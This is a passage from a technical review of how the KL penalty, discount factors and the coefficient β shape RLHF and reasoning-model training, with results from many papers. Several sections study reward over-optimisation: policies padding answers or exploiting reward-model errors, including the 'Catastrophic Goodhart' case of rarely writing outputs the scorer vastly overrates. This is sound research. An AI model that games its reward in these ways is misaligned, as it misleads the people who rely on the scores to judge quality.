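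Accuracy stayed the same partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose $\gamma$. They tried several values and, among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, kept the one that gave the shortest answers. The table therefore shows that a suitable $\gamma$ existed for each model, but not how hard it is to find. In a separate sweep on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values of $\gamma$ reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

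GRPO also makes the pressure towards short answers depend less on $\gamma$ than the theory suggests. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and have 100, 150, 200 and 250 reasoning tokens. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shortest response has an advantage of about 1.35 and the longest about −1.33, whether $\gamma$ is 0.999 or 0.9999. So when the policy reliably answers a question correctly, even a tiny discount produces full-sized updates towards shorter answers.

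### Different discounts for different rewards

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gave each kind of reward its own discount factor. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at length, with up to 14,336 tokens per response. As the response got longer, the score for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1, and the score for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0 to encourage more thought on hard questions. The policy learned to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, so the team added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a repeated run of 40.

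They changed PPO's advantage to

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_m \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

where $m$ runs over the kinds of reward. This is the return minus the value, as with $\lambda$ = 1, but each reward shrinks at its own rate. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| $\gamma$ for the score | $\gamma$ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
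| before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the score by a factor of 0.99 left the model worse than before reinforcement learning on all four tests. The model also abandoned approaches quickly, writing "alternatively" more often. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of credit for early steps towards an answer. A mild discount on the repetition penalty helped on three of the four tests, perhaps because it directs the penalty at the tokens that repeat. Those differences are only one or two points, so the best discount is uncertain.

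Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting the score caused almost no loss of accuracy. Their method of discounting probably explains much of the difference between their result and that of Yeo and colleagues. Ayoub and colleagues gave every token in a response the same discounted score. Yeo and colleagues discounted from each token's own position, so with $\gamma$ = 0.999, a token 5,000 places before the end received 0.7% of the score. Both methods make the reward depend on the length of the answer, but discounting by token position also reduces the credit given to early reasoning.

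A discount can also apply to each turn of an interaction. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with feedback on whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of $\gamma$ led to fewer guesses, approaching the 5.6 ($\log_2 50$) that Liu and colleagues give as the optimum, although binary search takes 4.9 guesses on average and at most 6. The discount did not penalise the reasoning within a turn. Liu and colleagues say that treating a whole interaction as one action, as GRPO does, effectively fixes $\gamma$ at 1. A program could still multiply the final score by $\gamma$ once per turn, much as Ayoub and colleagues did per token.

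### When each token's return is only its own reward

At $\gamma$ = 0, the returns in the running example are just the rewards, −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 0.99, and the score affects only the last token's return. This setting makes sense only when every token has an informative reward. On-policy distillation meets that condition, because a student model writes the responses and a teacher model supplies a probability for every token.

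*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, replaces the reference model with a teacher. Each token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the model being trained. The method needs no reward-model score or value model, and the company notes that a program with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to use it. Training can also use unfinished responses, since no reward depends on the ending.

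In one example of this credit assignment, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong answer. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

Thinking Machines started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 400,000 reasoning examples, which scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. In earlier figures from the Qwen team, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. These results show that distillation is efficient, but they give little evidence about the choice of $\gamma$. Thinking Machines calls values above zero "more mathematically correct" and reports, without figures, that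 they did not improve performance.

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 is less of a compromise in distillation than in RLHF. A KL divergence over whole responses is zero only if the divergence at every position is zero. If the student can match the teacher exactly, the optimum is therefore the same with $\gamma$ = 0 as with $\gamma$ = 1, and the discount affects only how training reaches it. In RLHF, the score pulls the policy away from the reference model, and the best choice of an early token depends on what follows.

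The update still differs. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a discount, unlike a baseline, changes the expected gradient, because it drops terms whose average is generally not zero, but it also makes the gradient less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives worst-case bounds on the variance that grow with the square of the response length at $\gamma$ = 0 and with its fourth power at $\gamma$ = 1. The gradient has one term per token, and at $\gamma$ = 1 each term also contains a sum over all later tokens. The bounds may be far from the variance in real runs, but higher $\gamma$ also led to noisier gradients and less stable training in a toy experiment in the same paper.

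Ignoring later tokens can even help early in training. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) works through a case with two possible tokens at each position. After the first token A, the student chooses evenly between the two, while the teacher picks one with a high probability, $1-\delta$. Each later position then adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta(1-\delta)}$ to the divergence. For $\delta$ = 0.01, this is 1.6 nats per position, or about 161 nats over 100 positions. Suppose the teacher also gives A a probability of 0.99, but the student already matches the teacher after the alternative, B. The teacher's preference for A contributes only 4.6 nats, so training at $\gamma$ = 1 would at first make A less likely, whereas training at $\gamma$ = 0 makes it more likely from the start.

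The shortcut does change the optimum when the student can't match its target everywhere. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows this for a student with several teachers. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. They agree on everything after A, but after B one gives the next two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. The whole-response optimum gives A a probability of 62.5%, because the student can't match both teachers after B. With $\gamma$ = 0, the student gives A a probability of 50%.

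Tang and Munos, by contrast, found that including later log-ratios helped in their distillation test. Both findings can be right, because Tang and Munos measured the divergence itself, while Thinking Machines measured performance and started from a student that had already trained on similar reasoning.

### How the penalty affects length

Because the expected penalty at each token is never negative, longer responses tend to have larger total penalties. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, the total penalty is 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 1.0 for a 1,000-token answer, which is as large as the reward for a correct answer. When the penalty is part of the reward and $\gamma$ = 1, ending a response avoids all later penalties, which raises the end token's advantage.

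At the optimum of the penalised objective, two answers with equal scores still keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, even if one is ten times as long, so the objective does not inherently favour short answers. A policy that stops earlier than the reference model would has also diverged from it. The penalty therefore favours short answers mainly while the policy has drifted in ways that earn no extra score. Otherwise, it pulls answer length back towards the reference model's.

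This can make answers longer. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO and a $\beta$ of 0.01, responses first became shorter and then longer, but never exceeded their original length. The divergence from the reference model fell as the responses grew. They suspect that the penalty was pulling the policy back toward the reference model's longer answers, but they report no run without the penalty to test this.

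Fatemi and colleagues attribute the opposite effect, shorter responses, to the KL penalty. They trained a model with GRPO on four problems it never solved, so all the advantages were zero and only the penalty remained. Its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, which they say is "likely" because shorter responses have smaller penalties. But a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model already has a penalty of zero, so shortening its responses can't lower the penalty. Something else must have moved the policy first, perhaps small numerical errors, which Adam can turn into full-sized steps when gradients are close to zero.

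Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide reasoning into attempts at a solution, which may run to hundreds of tokens, and short decisions to stop or try again. An attempt of $L$ tokens has $L$ log-ratios and a decision has only one, so they conclude that the penalty restrains the attempts heavily and the decisions hardly at all. Their count leaves out the score's gradient, which also has $L$ terms for an attempt.

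The paper also says that GRPO puts the penalty in the reward, but GRPO puts it in the loss, and this difference affects the conclusion. With the penalty in the reward, the return for a decision to retry includes all the penalties of the next attempt, as the paper's own recursive formula shows. For a 300-token attempt, at 0.02 nats per token and $\beta$ = 0.05, retrying adds a penalty of 0.3, so it increases the expected return only if it raises the chance of a correct final answer by more than 30 percentage points. In GRPO's loss, the decision is penalized only through its own log-ratio.

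Zhao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication. The model trained with reinforcement learning got 90% of products of three-digit and six-digit numbers right, compared with 49% for a model trained to imitate examples of self-correction. But they didn't vary the penalty, so their results can't show that it caused the difference.

### How the score affects length

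Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the rise in reward in three RLHF settings. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised training.

The KL penalty offers limited protection against such a preference. Suppose a reward model scores an answer 0.5 points higher for an extra 100 tokens of padding. At 0.02 nats per token and $\beta$ = 0.05, the penalty for those tokens is only 0.1. Under the optimal policy, the extra half point multiplies the padded answer's odds relative to the shorter one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the shorter answer remains more likely only if padding is extremely rare under the reference model.

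Answers can also grow longer when the score ignores length. Yeo and colleagues gave two models a score of 1 for each correct answer, with $\beta$ = 0.01, and both wrote longer and longer responses until they filled the 16,000-token context window. Accuracy then fell because many responses were cut off before giving an answer. When the researchers instead gave higher scores to longer correct answers, length grew very rapidly.

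Training on easier problems can reverse the growth in response length. Fatemi and colleagues further trained two reasoning models with PPO on eight MATH problems that the models could sometimes solve. Across four tests, average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Both models lost between 1 and 3 points on each of the three mathematics tests, but large gains on science and engineering questions raised their average accuracy slightly.

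## 2020 to 2026: how strong the penalty should be, and whether to keep it

Training with a reward model that favours long answers can lead a policy to pad its responses. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses falls. The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation may also prevent improvement. The best β therefore depends on how far the policy can move before the reward model's scores become unreliable.

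### Finding the peak

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of penalty coefficients, so some stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it, one to a divergence of 250 nats. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that had moved a little wrote better summaries than the reference model. For policies that had moved further, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries.

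A later version of their reward model was worse at recognising improvements that shortened a summary, which is the kind of weakness that training can exploit. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits also made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

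Tracing such curves with human labellers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised policies against the proxy score and treated the gold score as true quality.

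The gold score first rose and then fell. If $D$ is the KL divergence from the initial policy and $d = \sqrt{D}$, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants and the initial policy scores zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at a divergence of $e^{2(a/b-1)}$. For example, with $a$ = 1 and two invented values of $b$:

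| $b$ | Divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Gold score at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.2 | 1.9 |

In the experiments, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, so larger models did better because they had a smaller $b$. As the table shows, a modest reduction in $b$ can double the distance the policy can usefully move. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

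Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted the data, and they note that it probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope becomes infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Training without a separate reward model therefore does not avoid over-optimisation.

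### The penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran almost all these experiments with β set to zero. When they varied β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. The penalty made each run level off at a smaller divergence, and stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold score.

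The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This is expected because the objective favours the changes that gain the most proxy score per nat. But the higher proxy score brought no measurable gain in the quality score, so the gap between the two scores widened.

The researchers caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO's clipping also slowed the policy's drift, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a developer has to stop the run at the right moment. Even if the penalty only acts like early stopping, it is useful because a penalised run can settle. Choosing either the stopping point or the penalty strength requires some measure of quality other than the reward-model score.

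A divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, peaked at far fewer nats of divergence than reinforcement learning did.

### More data and larger reward models

How should the limit on divergence grow with the number of human comparisons, $M$? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a divergence of at most $D$ can improve on the reference model by no more than

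$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies even to a policy optimized on the true rewards. The second comes from the amount of data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the best of that many random draws exceeds the average by only a limited amount. Once $D$ exceeds the second limit, increasing it further can't raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. If $pM$ is 1,000, the second limit is 7.6 nats. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only to 14.5 nats.

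The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the reference model's probabilities, not PPO, so the experiments are better evidence for the slow growth with data than for any particular number of nats in RLHF.

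Better reward models can also justify a smaller β. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO and tried β values from 0.01 to 0.05. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance fell sharply as β shrank, so they used 0.05. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance held up better at low β, and they used 0.0325.

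Ivison and colleagues see this as evidence that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. The scale of the scores could be another cause, because they did not normalise them. If the larger model's scores had 65% of the smaller one's spread, a β of 0.0325 would restrain the policy as much as 0.05 did with the smaller model. However, they found their PPO runs robust to differences in the range of scores.

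The best β also depended on the test. The lowest β gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the judge probably shared some of their errors. Training for longer also led to over-optimisation that AlpacaEval 2 did not reveal. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving over three passes through the prompts, but GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass and the ability to follow checkable instructions peaked after half a pass.

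### High scores at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can be unsafe even when it is close to the reference model, if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, although these experiments suggest that a close enough policy is safe. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and study how quickly the probability of a high score falls as the score increases, among the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with positive $t$.

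Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model, except that it produces responses scoring above some threshold more often, with probability 10 divided by the threshold. This raises the average score by at least about 10 points. The table compares the divergence this requires when the reference model's probability of scoring above $x$ is $1/x^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-x}$, which is not.

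| Threshold | Share of such responses | Divergence, $1/x^2$ | Divergence, $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can gain the same 10 points with arbitrarily little divergence by almost always writing ordinary responses and very rarely writing one that the reward model vastly overrates. Its true quality then hardly changes. The penalised objective has no maximum for any positive β, because the score can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. This result requires the score to be heavy-tailed under the reference model, and the conclusion that quality does not improve also requires true quality to be light-tailed. Neither requires an assumption about how errors relate to quality.

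The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice both the score and the divergence would more likely grow. They also prove that if errors and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's expected quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

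They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. For Starling 7B, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02 points.

Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain them either, because Gao and colleagues show that with such errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The errors more likely depend on the content of the response, as they do when a reward model scores long responses too highly. Kwa and colleagues also think that independence fails in practice, so their result offers little reassurance about real RLHF runs.

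### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers

A score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no heavy tail, and it stays accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared this kind of score with a learned reward model on arithmetic puzzles, using PPO without a KL penalty. With the correctness score, performance kept improving. With the reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below the starting point, as the policy produced responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong one blocked learning and a weak one still let performance fall.

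In March 2025, three papers on training reasoning models with checked answers dropped the penalty:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that divides neither by the standard deviation of the group's scores nor by the length of the response. They argue that the penalty exists to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, so an automatic checker makes it unnecessary. Removing it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.
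- *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that learning to reason at length can take a model far from its starting point, so there is no need to hold it back.
- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO with γ and λ both at 1 and found that it trained stably without any penalty.

Only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested the effect of removing the penalty. Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hu and colleagues compared training with no penalty, with a penalty in the reward, and with a penalty in the loss. Training without a penalty gave the longest responses and the best average score across two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. In a second test, on a Llama 3.1 model, the best combination was again λ = 1 and no penalty in the loss. *DAPO* reports how much each of its other changes contributed as the score on AIME 2024 rose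 from 30 to 50, but not the effect of removing the penalty. Liu and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* for the claim that removing the penalty may improve performance.

Other experiments on mathematics support the same conclusion. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an ablation that added a K3 penalty to the loss in the second stage of training. The penalty quickly reduced the policy's divergence to almost zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little after that. This is evidence only against a penalty that strong. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a β of 0.0001 than with 0.001, and Shah and colleagues also got higher accuracy with lower coefficients.

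Without the penalty, a model trained only on mathematics may lose other abilities. The 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, trained without it, did not lose general knowledge by the usual measures. It scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, up from 83.3 for the base model, and 74.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro, up from 55.1. These tests barely measure writing style or conversation, which a checker of final answers doesn't assess either.

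Not all developers followed this advice. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the projects without a penalty in the loss, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those with one. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long responses, dropped the penalty, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open base models, kept it. Both groups in the survey report substantial improvements, so training could succeed with or without the penalty.

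The 2026 papers on TPPO and SPPO also set β to zero, while DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, kept a corrected penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations for training on preference scores still used a penalty in 2026. Companies with closed models often say little about such choices. *DAPO* cites OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model as an example that conceals key training details.

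### Old samples and moving references

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* updated its policy only once per batch, so every response came from the current policy. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, responses came from older policies, and a suitable penalty stabilised otherwise unstable training. A penalty can therefore be useful when answers are checked, for reasons unrelated to errors in the score.

A fixed reference model eventually limits progress in a long run, so some developers update it. The simplest way is to reset it by replacing it with a copy of the current policy. This returns all log-ratios to zero, so the policy can move further from the original reference. Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

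The formula for the best policy shows what resets do to the objective. Suppose that training reaches the optimum before each reset. Every stage then multiplies the probabilities by the same factor $e^{R/\beta}$, so after $n$ stages

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{nR(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the optimum for the original reference model with a coefficient of β/n. In the film review example at β = 1, the fine review's probability rises from 20% to 40% after one stage, 65% after two and 83% after three. After ten stages it is 99.98%, the same as with β = 0.1 and no resets. With resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but not how far it moves in total. That is harmless when the score is reliable, but with a learned reward model the penalty only delays over-optimisation.

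*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) moves the reference a little at every step instead. Its weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights θ:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

If the policy moves steadily, the reference settles about $1/(1-\eta)$ steps behind it, or 100 steps for η = 0.99. The penalty then applies to roughly the last hundred steps of movement, and the effect of older changes gradually fades. Researchers tried moving averages in preference training in 2024, and Zhang and Ba later applied them to reasoning and to agents that use search engines.

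Near a steady state, each step multiplies the gap between policy and reference by $\eta - \alpha\beta f$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $f$ measures how sensitive the policy's output is to the weights in a given direction. The gap stays bounded if $\alpha\beta f$ is below $1+\eta$ in every direction. A $\beta$ that is too large can therefore make training unstable even with a moving reference.

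On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter model answers questions with a search engine, it scored 45.8%, compared with 29.7% for GRPO. The method also replaces K3 with a more exact estimate that sums over the most probable tokens, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the moving average. In mathematics, Zhang and Ba also report that the moving average raised the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, which suggests that it did not improve single answers by reducing variety.

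They advise putting a per-token penalty in the loss for long reasoning, because penalizing each token for all later divergence did not help in their experiments. Shah and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a fixed reference and, in their main tests, responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Nobody has yet separated the effects of response length, penalty placement and a moving reference.

### What β does to variety

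The penalty is also supposed to stop the policy from settling on a single way of answering. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) take a sceptical view of this in the title of their paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*. The optimum makes it possible to see when a loss of variety is part of the objective itself. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

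Only the difference in scores divided by β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Suppose a reward model gives two equally good answers scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the reference model writes each equally often. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the first 1.6 times as often as the second. At β = 0.01, it writes the first 148 times as often, although the difference in scores may be noise. A policy with a small β can therefore lose most of its variety by optimising the penalised objective correctly.

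When the reward comes from checking answers, every correct response scores 1, so the optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities that correct responses have under the reference model. If one correct solution is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, the rarer one would need a score β log 100 higher to become equally likely. That difference is 0.46 points at β = 0.1 and less than 0.005 at β = 0.001, so at low coefficients even a tiny bonus for unusual solutions would greatly change the relative probabilities.
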